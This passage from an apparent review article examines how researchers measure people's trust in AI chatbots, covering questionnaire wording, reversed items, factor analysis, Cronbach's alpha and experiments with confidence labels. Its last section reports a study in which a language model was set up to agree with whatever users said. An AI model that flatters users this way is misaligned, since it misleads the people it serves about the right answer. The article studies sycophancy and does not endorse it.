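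Another approach is to let people choose the words. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked a large sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___", reasoning that people often struggle to describe their perceptions of AI in standard surveys. The answers included tools, friends and thieves. People who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less. "Thief" expresses a specific suspicion about whose interests AI serves, which a respondent could not have expressed by rating "considerate" at 2 out of 7. However, metaphors are hard to score. The researchers used language models to estimate how warm, competent and human-like each one was, so their measure depends on those models' associations as well as the respondents'.

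### Ease of use

The questionnaires by Jian, Körber, Hoffman, and Malle and Ullman contain no item explicitly about whether the system is easy to use. This omission is a choice about what to count as trust. Lauer and colleagues measured usability with a separate 16-item questionnaire, on which the experts gave "easy to use" an average of 4 out of 5. *The association between generative AI acceptance and college students' career preparation* also treats ease of use separately, as "effort expectancy", and examines its relationship with trust.

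Some older questionnaires cover ease of use. A generic one by Adams and colleagues (2003) includes the item "How easy is it to use?" alongside questions about usefulness, reliability, accuracy, understanding and liking. Respondents then rank the six qualities by importance, which few other questionnaires ask them to do.

Other questionnaires include ease of use under another name. A questionnaire by Shih-Yi Chien and colleagues (2018) includes "GPS is user-friendly" in a group of items labelled process and transparency. Madsen and Gregor's understandability subscale contains "It is easy to follow what the system does" and an item on whether users recognise what to do to get the advice they need. *Metrics for Explainable AI* suggests that both items are about usability. Researchers who use either group of items could mistake an effect of ease of use for an effect of transparency.

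The wording of questions about effort can greatly affect the answers. Choudhury and Shamszare used two items, rated from 1 to 4. "Using ChatGPT was mentally demanding" averaged 3.21, so most people seem to have agreed, but "I had to work hard to use ChatGPT" averaged only 2.20. Combining them gives an average of about 2.7, a moderate workload that describes neither answer well. Respondents may have found their tasks demanding even though the chatbot was easy to operate. For example, someone could easily type a question about tax law but struggle to understand the reply.

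### Transparency

Some transparency items ask whether the system is open and honest, and others ask whether the user feels they understand it.

Malle and Ullman's transparent subscale is about honesty. Its words are "transparent", "genuine", "sincere" and "candid". When people in the sorting study named their groups, they most often called this one "honest". In the first version of the measure, the subscale was called sincere and contained "authentic" instead of "transparent". A researcher who switched to the second version would therefore report on transparency instead of sincerity, although only one of the four words had changed.

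Körber's items are about understanding: "I was able to understand why things happened" and "The system state was always clear to me". A chatbot that admits it can't tell a user how it produced an answer might score well on honesty but badly on these items, because the user still doesn't know how it works. A clear and convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the chatbot reached its answer could produce the opposite scores.

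Choudhury and Shamszare use the item "ChatGPT is transparent", which leaves respondents to decide what "transparent" means. The item is short and easy to answer, but two people who both choose "agree" may understand the word differently.

Users may also think they understand a system when they don't. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* explicitly describes its transparency ratings as users' perceptions rather than technical properties of the systems. To find out whether someone understands a chatbot, a researcher would have to test them, for instance by asking them to predict when it will make a mistake.

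Users can agree with some items under this heading without even feeling that they understand the system. One of Madsen and Gregor's understandability items begins "Although I may not know exactly how the system works" and continues with a claim that the user knows how to use it to make decisions. A user who has no idea how the system works can agree strongly and raise its understandability score.

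Chien and colleagues' transparency items for GPS include "GPS uses appropriate methods to reach decisions". Madsen and Gregor have the same item, with "the system" in place of "GPS", but they count it as technical competence. Both classifications are defensible, since a user needs some idea of the methods (transparency) to judge whether they are good (competence). But if one study found that transparency predicted trust and another found that competence did, both results might come from answers to this item.

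Hoffman and colleagues measure understanding outside their trust scale, in an Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Its first item is about whether the user understands from the explanation how the software works.

### Several claims in one item

Some faults of wording make an item hard to interpret whichever element it belongs to. The most common is asking for one answer to several questions. One of Choudhury and Shamszare's trust items reads "ChatGPT will not cause harm, manipulate its responses, or create negative consequences for me". A user who believes that ChatGPT slants its answers to please people, but that this has never harmed them, would agree with part of the item and disagree with another part. The 1-to-4 scale has no midpoint, so they can't give a neutral answer.

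The word "not" will also lead some people who read quickly to give the opposite of the answer they intend, because to report that ChatGPT does cause harm, they have to disagree with the statement that it will not.

Jian's item "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs" has a milder version of the problem. Respondents know how to answer, because they can agree if they are suspicious of any of the three. But the researcher can't tell whether they think the system is malicious or merely inaccurate, which is roughly the difference between alignment and dependability.

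One question in the Cahour and Forzy scale, as *Metrics for Explainable AI* adapts it, asks "Is the [tool] reliable? Do you think it is safe?", but the answers cover only safety, from "not at all safe" to "completely safe". A user who thinks a cruise control is safe because it constantly switches itself off cannot report here that it is unreliable.

### Different items that repeat a word

Choudhury and Shamszare use "dependable" in two items. One covers whether ChatGPT is reliable in providing "consistent and dependable information", and the other whether it is trustworthy "in the sense that it is dependable and credible". The items seem meant to measure reliability and trustworthiness separately, but a respondent who cares mainly about dependability will answer both the same way. The average scores were almost identical, at 3.16 and 3.17.

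Jian's scale has separate items for "dependable" and "reliable", and *Metrics for Explainable AI* argues that its first four items, on deception, underhandedness, suspicion and wariness, all seem to cover the same thing. This may be too harsh, since a doctor can be wary of a new diagnostic system because mistakes would be serious, without suspecting it of deceiving anyone. But where items do repeat each other, they add no information and make the scale look more consistent than it otherwise would. Cronbach's alpha rises when people answer different items similarly, even if the researcher has only asked the same thing twice.

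An item can also repeat something the study measures elsewhere. *Perceptions of ChatGPT in healthcare* measures trust with five items, one of which is about whether ChatGPT is "more useful than other sources of information", but it also has a separate scale for perceived usefulness. A respondent who finds ChatGPT useful will tend to score higher on both scales, so the two would correlate to some extent even if usefulness had no effect on trust.

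### Reversed items

Researchers include negative items partly because some people agree with almost anything. Someone who agrees both that a system is reliable and that it is likely to malfunction may not be reading carefully. The trust items in the American ChatGPT survey are all favourable to ChatGPT, so they can't be used to check for this. "Mentally demanding" had a high average score of 3.21, the same as "ChatGPT improves my work efficiency" and close to the averages for the trust items. People may have found ChatGPT both demanding and helpful, but some may have agreed with the items regardless of what they said.

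Researchers as well as respondents can misread reversed items. In the usability results that Lauer and colleagues report, a low score on a negative item is favourable. The item "unable to handle errors" averaged 1.8, which means the experts mostly disagreed that the chatbot couldn't handle errors. Lauer and colleagues nevertheless mark this result as a critical weakness, while they mark "complex usage", with a slightly worse average of 2.0, as favourable.

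In the same paper's trust results, the item on suspicion has an average of 3.8. The researchers had already reversed this item, so a higher number means less suspicion. The overall trust score of 48.8 per cent confirms this, because it matches the average of the eight printed numbers without further reversal. Readers have to work out whether the item was reversed before they can tell whether the experts were suspicious.

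A negative item is also not always the exact opposite of trust. Agreeing with "I am wary of the [tool]" lowers a system's score on Hoffman's scale, but it is sensible to be wary of a chatbot that invents references. *Metrics for Explainable AI* itself stresses that mistrust can be justified and that users should learn when not to rely on a system. A course that taught students to check references might succeed even if it lowered their trust scores.

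### Adaptations that keep the name

Researchers often adapt an established questionnaire to a new system, which is reasonable if the changes are small. For *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues gave 20 people software that lets users train machine-learning models without programming and explains the models' predictions. They measured trust with ten items that they describe as an adaptation of Körber's questionnaire, but few of the items closely resemble his.

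| Körber | Abarca and colleagues |
|---|---|
| "I already know similar systems" | "I am familiar with systems similar to this one" |
| "The system reacts unpredictably" | "I can easily predict the system's behavior based on my interactions" |
| "I can rely on the system" | "I feel confident in relying on the model's outputs after receiving explanations" |
| No equivalent | "I would recommend using this system to others in similar tasks" |

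The familiarity item has barely changed. The predictability item was a negative statement about the system and is now a positive one about the user's ability to predict what the system will do. The new version has no negative items, whereas Körber's has five. It also drops the questions about whether the user understood why things happened and whether the developers are trustworthy.

The biggest change is that three of the ten items mention explanations. One reads "Explanations make it easier to decide when to trust or not trust the system", which nearly repeats an item from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire the same participants filled in. Agreement with it shows that people liked the explanations, not that they trusted the software. Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations improved perceived predictability and confidence, but every participant received explanations,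 so the study had no comparison group without them.

Adapting a scale can also change what it measures trust in. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a German version of a Trust in Automation scale that closely resembles Jian's, with items about the explanation instead of the system. "The system provides security" became "The explanation provides security", although participants never saw this item because of a technical error. Someone could trust an explanation completely because it accurately showed that the system's answer was a guess, which would also be a reason to distrust the system.

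Small changes can add up as an item passes from one questionnaire to the next. "I like using the system for decision making" began as a measure of personal attachment in Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire. Hoffman and colleagues moved it into a general trust scale. In Lauer and colleagues' list it appears as "suitable for decision-making", which is no longer about liking. Lauer and colleagues say they adapted their items from another instrument, the Trust Scale for the AI Context, although they also cite Hoffman's work. A reader who saw only that instrument's name would have trouble tracing the item to a measure of personal attachment.

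### From answers to scores

The example below uses ten items from these questionnaires, with any product's name replaced by "the system". Two invented customers of a travel company, Priya and Daniel, rate its chatbot from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). For negative items, the table shows the original answer, then the reversed one (6 minus the original).

| Element | Item | Priya | Daniel |
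|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | The system works reliably | 5 | 2 |
| Dependability | The system might make sporadic errors | 2 → 4 | 5 → 1 |
| Predictability | The system responds the same way under the same conditions | 4 | 2 |
| Predictability | The system reacts unpredictably | 2 → 4 | 4 → 2 |
| Alignment | The developers take my well-being seriously | 2 | 4 |
| Alignment | The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 4 → 2 | 2 → 4 |
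| Ease of use | The system is user-friendly | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of use | I had to work hard to use the system | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Transparency | The system state was always clear to me | 2 | 4 |
| Transparency | I was able to understand why things happened | 1 | 5 |

Averaging the two answers for each element, after reversal, gives these scores.

| | Dependability | Predictability | Alignment | Ease of use | Transparency | Overall |
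|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Daniel | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

Priya and Daniel have the same overall score but opposite profiles. Priya gets correct flight times whenever she asks, but she suspects the chatbot of steering her towards the company's own hotels, and it never explains its recommendations. Daniel can see why it recommends each hotel and believes the company is looking after him, but it has twice given him the wrong departure time.

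If the researcher forgot to reverse the negative items, both customers would score 3.5 for dependability, 3 for predictability and 3 for alignment. Priya's overall score would fall to 2.8 and Daniel's would rise to 3.4, so Daniel would appear to trust the chatbot more.

Each element has two items here, so each counts equally. Many real questionnaires are less balanced. In an average of all nineteen of Körber's items, the two about developers would make up only about a tenth of the score. The average would also include the user's familiarity with similar systems, which is not an element of trust in Körber's theory, according to notes on the questionnaire at Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

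Ullman and Malle treat "Does Not Fit" answers as missing and average the remaining ratings, which creates another imbalance. If Priya rated all four benevolence words but Daniel chose "Does Not Fit" for "kind" and "considerate", his score would depend only on "benevolent" and "has goodwill". This is probably better than forcing him to rate a chatbot's kindness, but their scores would not measure quite the same thing.

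The choice of questionnaire could also give Priya and Daniel different scores without any change in their views. Hoffman's trust scale has several items about whether the tool works well and gives the right answers, one about predictability, and none directly about transparency or good intentions. Priya would probably score well above Daniel on it, because it leaves out most of what he likes about the chatbot and most of what bothers her.

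## Statistical tests of whether the elements are separate

Separate scores for dependability and predictability are useful only if people answer the two sets of items differently. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which finds groups of items that vary together, and with tests of discriminant validity, which compare two scales directly. They have usually found fewer separate elements than they set out to measure.

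### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between every pair of items. Suppose a questionnaire has two items about whether a chatbot's answers are right and two about whether it is easy to use. If items on the same topic correlate strongly with each other but only weakly with items on the other topic, the simplest explanation is that two unobserved beliefs, or factors, influence the four answers.

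An item's loading is the strength of its link with a factor. Two items that load at 0.8 and 0.9 on the same factor, and on nothing else, should correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If they load on different factors that correlate at 0.5, the expected correlation falls to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. Software searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations.

Deciding how many factors there are still takes a lot of judgement, as De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) show in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight items, four about affective trust (an emotional bond with the model) and four about cognitive trust (a reasoned view that it is competent and reliable). They first tried the items on GPT-4, generating 800 sets of simulated answers, and then surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, 521 of whom had used a language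 model.

One common rule keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than a single item would. Another method, parallel analysis, compares each factor with what random data of the same size would produce. For the simulated answers, the first rule gave two factors and parallel analysis gave three. For the human answers, parallel analysis gave two, but two other criteria supported a single factor. De Duro and colleagues accepted that the data did not determine the number of factors, and chose two because their theory had two.

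The next step is rotation, which re-expresses the solution so that each item loads mainly on one factor, if possible. De Duro and colleagues used a rotation that lets the factors correlate, which is sensible because beliefs about the same chatbot probably do. The two factors correlated at 0.774. Three items loaded noticeably on both factors, and the researchers dropped two of them, leaving six items.

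Researchers also have to name the factors. De Duro and colleagues chose "closeness" and "reliance", although their reliance factor measures self-reported attitudes rather than behavior. One of its items is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". People who agreed with this tended to agree with the other reliance items, even though its second half describes someone who does not simply defer to the model. De Duro and colleagues suspect that some respondents answered only the first half.

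The analyses so far are exploratory factor analysis. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor, then measures how well that model fits the data, preferably new data. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be below 0.06. In a separate part of the sample, the six-item scale met both thresholds, with a CFI of 0.995 and an RMSEA of 0.046. A good fit shows that a structure is compatible with the answers, but a simpler structure might fit just as well, so it helps to test both.

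### What Cronbach's alpha leaves out

Many studies report only Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, the formula is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Choudhury and Shamszare reported an alpha of 0.876 for their seven items about trust in ChatGPT, which implies an average correlation of about 0.50:

7 × 0.50 / (1 + 6 × 0.50) = 3.5 / 4 = 0.875

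Their paper lists the alpha in the "Intent to Use" column, but the other figures in that column fit a seven-item scale, not the three items about intention.

Alpha rises with the number of items, even if the items are no more closely related. If the average correlation between items is 0.50, three items have an alpha of 0.75 and fourteen have an alpha of 0.93. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. They also recommend keeping alpha below 0.95, or even 0.9, because a very high value suggests that the items repeat one another.

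A high alpha also does not show that a scale measures one thing, because alpha uses the average correlation between items, which can hide separate groups of items. Suppose a scale has six items about dependability and six about ease of use. Items on the same topic correlate at 0.70, and items on different topics do not correlate at all. Of the 66 pairs, 30 are on the same topic, so the average correlation is about 0.32 and alpha is 0.85. Most researchers would accept that alpha, even though the scale measures two unrelated beliefs.

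The same problem occurs in real questionnaires. *Supporting creative agency* (2026), a study of generative AI in art education, reports an alpha of 0.927 for a whole questionnaire that covers seven constructs, including social influence, the effort users expect to need, and trust in generative AI. This high alpha does not mean that social influence and trust are the same thing.

Alpha is still useful for checking that an average is reasonably free of noise, once there are other reasons to think the items belong together. Razin and Feigh prefer a related measure, McDonald's omega, which does not assume that every item reflects the factor equally well. One version of omega estimates how much of the variation comes from a general factor that all the items share, which is closer to what researchers want to know when they combine several elements into one trust score.

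### Discriminant validity

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio is a common test of discriminant validity. It divides the average correlation between items from different scales by the typical correlation between items from the same scale. A ratio near 1 means that respondents hardly distinguish between the two scales. Researchers usually set the upper limit at 0.85 or 0.90.

For trust and intention to use ChatGPT, Choudhury and Shamszare found a ratio of 0.896, so the two scales narrowly passed their limit of 0.90. If the intention items correlated with one another at about 0.50, as the trust items did, a typical trust item would have correlated with a typical intention item at about 0.45. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.827 to 0.962, so the true ratio could be above the limit, and the scales would have failed under the stricter limit of 0.85. The ratio is probably high partly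 because the two sets of questions overlap in wording.

Other scales pass the test easily. *The impact of AI service quality on researchers' work wellbeing* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.589 between the perceived quality of an AI service and trust in AI. People who rated the service highly tended to trust AI more, but many must have rated the two quite differently.

### Three intended elements and two factors

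*Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, by Hyesun Choung, Prabu David and Arun Ross, reports the best-known test of elements taken from the 1995 theory of workplace trust. The researchers gave 640 American adults eleven survey items about smart technologies: three on benevolence, three on integrity and five on competence. The answers formed two factors. The benevolence and integrity items combined into one, which the researchers call human-like trust, and the competence items formed the other, functionality trust.

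"Smart technologies are reliable" and "Smart technologies are dependable" both loaded strongly on functionality trust, at 0.92 and 0.84. This suggests that people do not separate dependability from expertise, but the evidence is weak because the researchers wrote both as competence items and did not try to measure dependability separately. The item about keeping commitments and delivering on promises fitted least neatly, loading at 0.60 on human-like trust and 0.29 on functionality trust. It is also the closest item to dependability in the original theory about couples, where dependability was a judgement of character.

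People's scores for human-like and functionality trust correlated at 0.75. Noise in the answers lowers the correlation, and correcting for it with the scales' alphas gives about 0.82, so the two kinds of trust are close but still distinguishable. The paper's text and its table note give different methods of extracting and rotating the factors, so it isn't clear which analysis produced these loadings, but the pattern is strong enough that the choice probably matters little.

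In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) gave the same items to 403 American adults, who rated a chatbot after reading a short description of it. A model with three factors fitted only slightly better than one with two (CFI 0.957 against 0.955). Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, which was higher than the figures for how well each accounted for its own items (0.814 and 0.899). By the Fornell-Larcker criterion, this means that benevolence and integrity are not distinct, and the researchers kept two factors.

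Factor analysis finds the distinctions that respondents made about particular systems, so these results do not show that people are unable to tell benevolence from integrity. A married couple who benefit from a bank's discrimination against single people have a reason to separate the two. Someone rating "smart technologies" in general, or a chatbot they have not yet used, has much less reason to do so. Ratings of a system that treated its users well but others unfairly might produce three factors.

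Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment that better supports the split between human-like and functionality trust. They told some participants that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese, though everyone later talked to the same model. Participants who were told it was Chinese reported the same functionality trust but less human-like trust, a modest difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the two factors measured the same attitude, the label should have affected both.

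*Trust and ethics in AI* (Choung, David and Ross, 2022) found that human-like and functionality trust also have partly different predictors. People who attached more importance to societal and environmental well-being as a requirement for AI tended to have more human-like trust, while those who attached more importance to accountability and technical robustness tended to have more functionality trust. However, a predictor can be significant for one kind of trust and not the other even when the two effects don't reliably differ. The sample is also probably not independent, since both papers describe an April 2021 survey with the same average trust scores to two decimal places.

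### Whether distrust is separate from trust

Jiun-Yin Jian and her colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, because ratings of the two correlated at about −0.95 when they developed their scale. Researchers later used the scale widely for AI, although Scharowski (2024) points out in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that no trust questionnaire had been validated specifically for that purpose.

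In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether trust and distrust are separate factors, using ratings from 1,485 people. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. One of the two systems performed well and the other performed badly. The bad chatbot said, for instance, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A one-factor model fitted the ratings poorly (CFI 0.887, RMSEA 0.157). A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better (CFI 0.952, RMSEA 0.103), although its RMSEA was still well above the usual limit.

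Trust and distrust ratings correlated at −0.70. This may exaggerate how closely they are linked, because it pools people who watched a video of a good system with people who watched a video of a bad one, and the videos pushed the two ratings in opposite directions. Among people who watched the same video, the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about −0.46.

The trust and distrust ratings also correlated differently with emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, whereas negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, each type of feeling should have correlated equally strongly with both ratings, but in opposite directions.

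The main difficulty is that all five distrust items are worded negatively and all seven trust items positively, so the two factors could reflect how people respond to negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust.

The factors could also reflect two of the elements. Most of the negative items are about deception, suspicion or harm, which is close to alignment, while several of the positive ones are about dependability. The item "The system has integrity" helps to test this idea because it is about motives or values but is worded positively. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, ran an exploratory factor analysis on ratings of this scale from 270 people who had read short stories about AI systems. The integrity item loaded on the same factor as "dependable"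 and "reliable", not with the items about deception. This fits an effect of wording, or a real difference between trust and distrust, better than a split between alignment and dependability.

A clearer test would include negatively worded items about performance, such as "The system often makes mistakes", and positively worded items about motives, such as "The system is honest with me". Answers that grouped by topic would give some support to the idea that the elements are separate, while answers that grouped by wording would give researchers reason to doubt many of the two-factor results.

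The two teams disagree about how to use the scale. Scharowski and colleagues advise strongly against averaging all twelve items. McGrath and colleagues averaged them (alpha = 0.94) and found that the average was much higher for systems that performed well. They also produced a three-item version for studies that measure trust repeatedly.

### Eight elements in sixteen items

In *Human and AI Trust*, Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025) began with more elements than most researchers. They developed, in six stages, a questionnaire about medical AI for non-experts.

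1. They took six elements from earlier research: technical competence, reliability, understandability, helpfulness, faith and personal attachment. A focus group led them to add institutional credibility and user autonomy.
2. Seven experts rated forty items, and the researchers kept sixteen, two for each element. Nine members of the public then explained what the items meant to them, which exposed some unclear words. One participant said that "vendors" made them think of food.
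3. They surveyed 300 people, who watched a two-minute video about a medical AI product and then answered the items.
4. They used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the answers fitted eight factors.
5. They checked reliability, both within the scale and when people answered it again up to an hour later.
6. They tested validity, including whether the eight elements were distinct from one another.

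The eight-factor model fitted well (CFI = 0.987), and a one-factor model fitted badly (CFI = 0.836). But alpha for the whole scale was 0.948, so a researcher who looked only at alpha might have reported a single, highly consistent measure of trust.

The tests of discriminant validity were less favourable to the eight elements. These are some of the heterotrait-monotrait ratios.

| Pair of elements | Ratio |
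|---|---|
| Reliability and helpfulness | 0.945 |
| Reliability and technical competence | 0.890 |
| Helpfulness and technical competence | 0.873 |
| Faith and personal attachment | 0.872 |
| Faith and institutional credibility | 0.868 |
| Reliability and understandability | 0.778 |
| Faith and understandability | 0.484 |

The first five ratios are above 0.85, and the first is also above 0.90. None of the other 23 pairs exceeds 0.85. As in the survey by Choung and her colleagues, people barely separated a system's reliability from its competence. Understandability was more distinct, which is some support for treating transparency as a separate element. But Larasati and colleagues define understandability as being able to form a mental model of the system and predict its behaviour, so it includes part of predictability. One of the two reliability items covers the rest of predictability, which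 is whether the system responds the same way under the same conditions.

The eight-factor model fits well, although several of its factors are hard to tell apart. A good fit does not show that the factors are far apart, because a factor model can allow two factors to correlate at 0.94 as easily as at 0.5. Some pairs of items also repeat the same words. Both helpfulness items mention effective and responsive help, and both institutional credibility items mention a reputable institution. Respondents will probably answer such items alike, which creates a small factor whether or not they hold a separate belief. A model that merged only reliability, competence and helpfulness would have been a more informative comparison than one that merged all eight factors.

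### Why related elements lose significance

Elements that overlap also cause problems in regression. Suppose 100 users rate a chatbot's dependability, its expertise and their overall trust in it, and dependability and expertise each correlate at 0.50 with trust. The table shows how the results of a regression with both predictors would vary with the correlation between them.

| Correlation between dependability and expertise | Coefficient for each | Standard error | Coefficient ÷ standard error |
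|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.3 |

A coefficient needs to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant. In the last row, neither predictor is significant, although each would be if the other were left out. Together they still account for 26 per cent of the variation in trust. Estimating the separate effect of dependability requires comparing users who differ on dependability but not on expertise, and there are very few such users when the two correlate at 0.9.

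Small differences in correlation can also determine which predictor appears to matter. If expertise still correlated at 0.50 with trust but dependability correlated at 0.45, and the two correlated at 0.9 with each other, the regression coefficient would be 0.50 for expertise and exactly zero for dependability. A reader could easily conclude that dependability doesn't matter. In another sample, the coefficients might be reversed.

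In a study by Larasati and colleagues, scores for each of eight elements of trust correlated with a single question about trust, at between 0.58 and 0.85. But when they put all sixteen items into one regression, thirteen were not significant. They concluded that most of the relationships were not linear and that the items could not predict trust. More likely, the items overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects. Their table appears to show how much of each item's variation the other items account for, and the figures run from 61 to 84 per cent. At 84 per cent, the standard error of an item's coefficient is about two and a half times as large as it would be if the item were unrelated to the others.

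Two of the three significant items were about faith, and one of those two was about believing the AI system over oneself when unsure of its result. That item is so close to trust itself that it would probably predict a trust rating better than most beliefs about the system would, even if those beliefs were the reason for the trust.

Overlap also makes it harder to combine studies. For their meta-analysis, Razin and Feigh collected the most-cited and best-validated questionnaires about trust in automation and robots and matched similar factors that had different names. They then combined the regression models from studies that used multi-factor questionnaires. They decided which factors to count as trust, and which as antecedents or correlates, only after seeing how the factors influence one another. They conclude that a consensus is emerging on the structure of trust in technology.

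The matching of terms across studies is valuable because researchers use different names for the same element, such as reliability in one study and competence in another. The combined regressions need more caution, because the coefficient for a factor depends on which other factors were in the model. Competence will look more important in a study that left out dependability than in one that included it. Most of the evidence also predates language models, so the consensus may not extend to conversational systems.

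### Whether ease of use belongs to trust

Researchers who study technology adoption usually measure ease of use separately from trust. *Factors shaping willingness to adopt generative artificial intelligence tools among university students* (2026) and *Supporting creative agency* both do this. In their second paper, Choudhury and Shamszare treat workload, which is close to the opposite of ease of use, as one of several possible influences on trust in ChatGPT.

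The argument for counting ease of use as an element of trust is that the two are correlated. In the larger survey by Choung and colleagues, ease of use correlated at 0.51 with human-like trust and 0.54 with functionality trust. Among the Edinburgh students, it was more closely associated with trust in ChatGPT than predictability was, and few people object to calling predictability an element. However, ease of use would also correlate with trust if it were only a cause of trust, so the correlations alone can't establish that it is an element.

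The wider pattern of correlations favours treating ease of use and trust as separate. Human-like and functionality trust correlated more closely with each other (0.75) than either did with ease of use. Ease of use correlated more closely with usefulness (0.67) and with the intention to use smart technologies (0.66) than with either kind of trust. It looks more like one reason people adopt technology than part of what they mean by trusting it.

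The researchers' statistical model gave a similar result. They estimated the total effect of ease of use on intention at 0.71, with only about 0.21 of that coming through trust. The rest was direct or came through usefulness and people's general attitude to the technology. These figures depend on the assumption that ease of use affects trust and not the reverse, and the researchers acknowledge that their correlations cannot establish causes.

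Their factor analysis could not settle the matter either, because it included only the trust items. Even if another study analysed both sets of items together and found that ease of use formed its own factor, supporters of the five elements could reply that each element should form its own factor, since each is meant to be distinct from the others. Statistics can show that ease of use differs from dependability, but whether it is part of trust depends on what trust means.

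If trust is a willingness to depend on a system, ease of use fits poorly as one of its elements. A pharmacist might find a drug database slow and confusing but trust it completely, and a teenager might find a chatbot easy to use but believe nothing it says. Neither attitude seems inconsistent. Transparency is open to the same objection, since a user can trust a system they don't understand. But understanding how a system works at least gives the user some evidence about whether to depend on it, which ease of use seldom does.

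Ease of use is better treated as a separate predictor of adoption and a possible antecedent of trust. If a study reports it separately, researchers who consider it part of trust can add it to the trust score later, but readers cannot remove it from a published average that already includes it.

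## Experiments and field studies that vary or track the elements

Experiments can test whether making a chatbot more dependable changes how much people trust it, whereas surveys can only show that people who find a chatbot dependable also tend to trust it. Researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of a system, so the groups should be alike in everything except the version they get. If one group trusts its version more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the gap to the difference between the versions.

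Changing only one element at a time is hard. Suppose a company adds sources to its chatbot's answers for a randomly chosen group of users, and they trust it more than other users do. Some may like being able to see where the answers come from, which is transparency. Others may never look at the sources but assume that a chatbot that has them is more often right, which is dependability. Random assignment shows that the sources increased trust, but not which element was responsible.

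### Confidence labels and sources

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on transparency with 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day.

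Most participants also saw an indicator of how far they could rely on the answer. The indicator was a label showing high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85 or 30), a row of source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. A comparison group saw only the answer. Participants rated how much they would trust the chatbot from 1 to 5. The researchers then told them whether the answer was correct and asked them to rate their trust again.

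Before participants knew whether the chatbot's answer was right, those who saw confidence labels or source icons trusted it slightly more than those who saw percentages, by about 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively. No indicator produced significantly more or less trust than showing nothing. Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared. Those who learned that it was right trusted the chatbot about 1.9 standard deviations more than those who learned that it was wrong.

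The study's design makes this weaker evidence that transparency hardly matters than it seems. A confidence label helps people guess whether an answer is right, so it should have no effect once they have found out, even if it was useful before. Comparing the types of indicator also averages over high and low confidence. An ideal label would raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, which could leave the average unchanged.

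People rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and answers marked low confidence at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to whether the answers were right, so uninformative labels affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

Participants saw only a screenshot, so they also couldn't open the sources. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, several said they valued sources as evidence they could inspect for themselves. The experiment therefore tested whether people trust a chatbot that appears to have sources, but not how being able to check those sources affects trust.

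The interviews suggest another reason why confidence indicators had little effect. Some people understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. She might well rate such a chatbot as transparent despite misunderstanding its confidence indicator.

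### Chatbots that agree with their users

Researchers cannot directly vary how aligned a chatbot seems, so they often vary how much it agrees with people. AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". A chatbot that agrees with a user may seem to share their values, but it doesn't serve their goals if they want the right answer.

In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer, consulted a language model and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version that Carro had set up to agree with whatever they said. They had to use the model for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

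Of the 50 people who used standard ChatGPT, 47 (94 per cent) followed the model on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 who used the flattering version (58 per cent). These figures are the shares of people who followed the model every time, so someone who followed it on two of the three questions would not count. Carro instead describes them as how much of the time people trusted the model.

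The measure also counts participants who keep their first guess as following a model that always agrees, even if they paid no attention to it. For example, someone who guessed that Napoleon died in June, was told this was correct and then answered June counts as having followed the model. The figure of 58 per cent may therefore exaggerate how many people trusted the flattering version.

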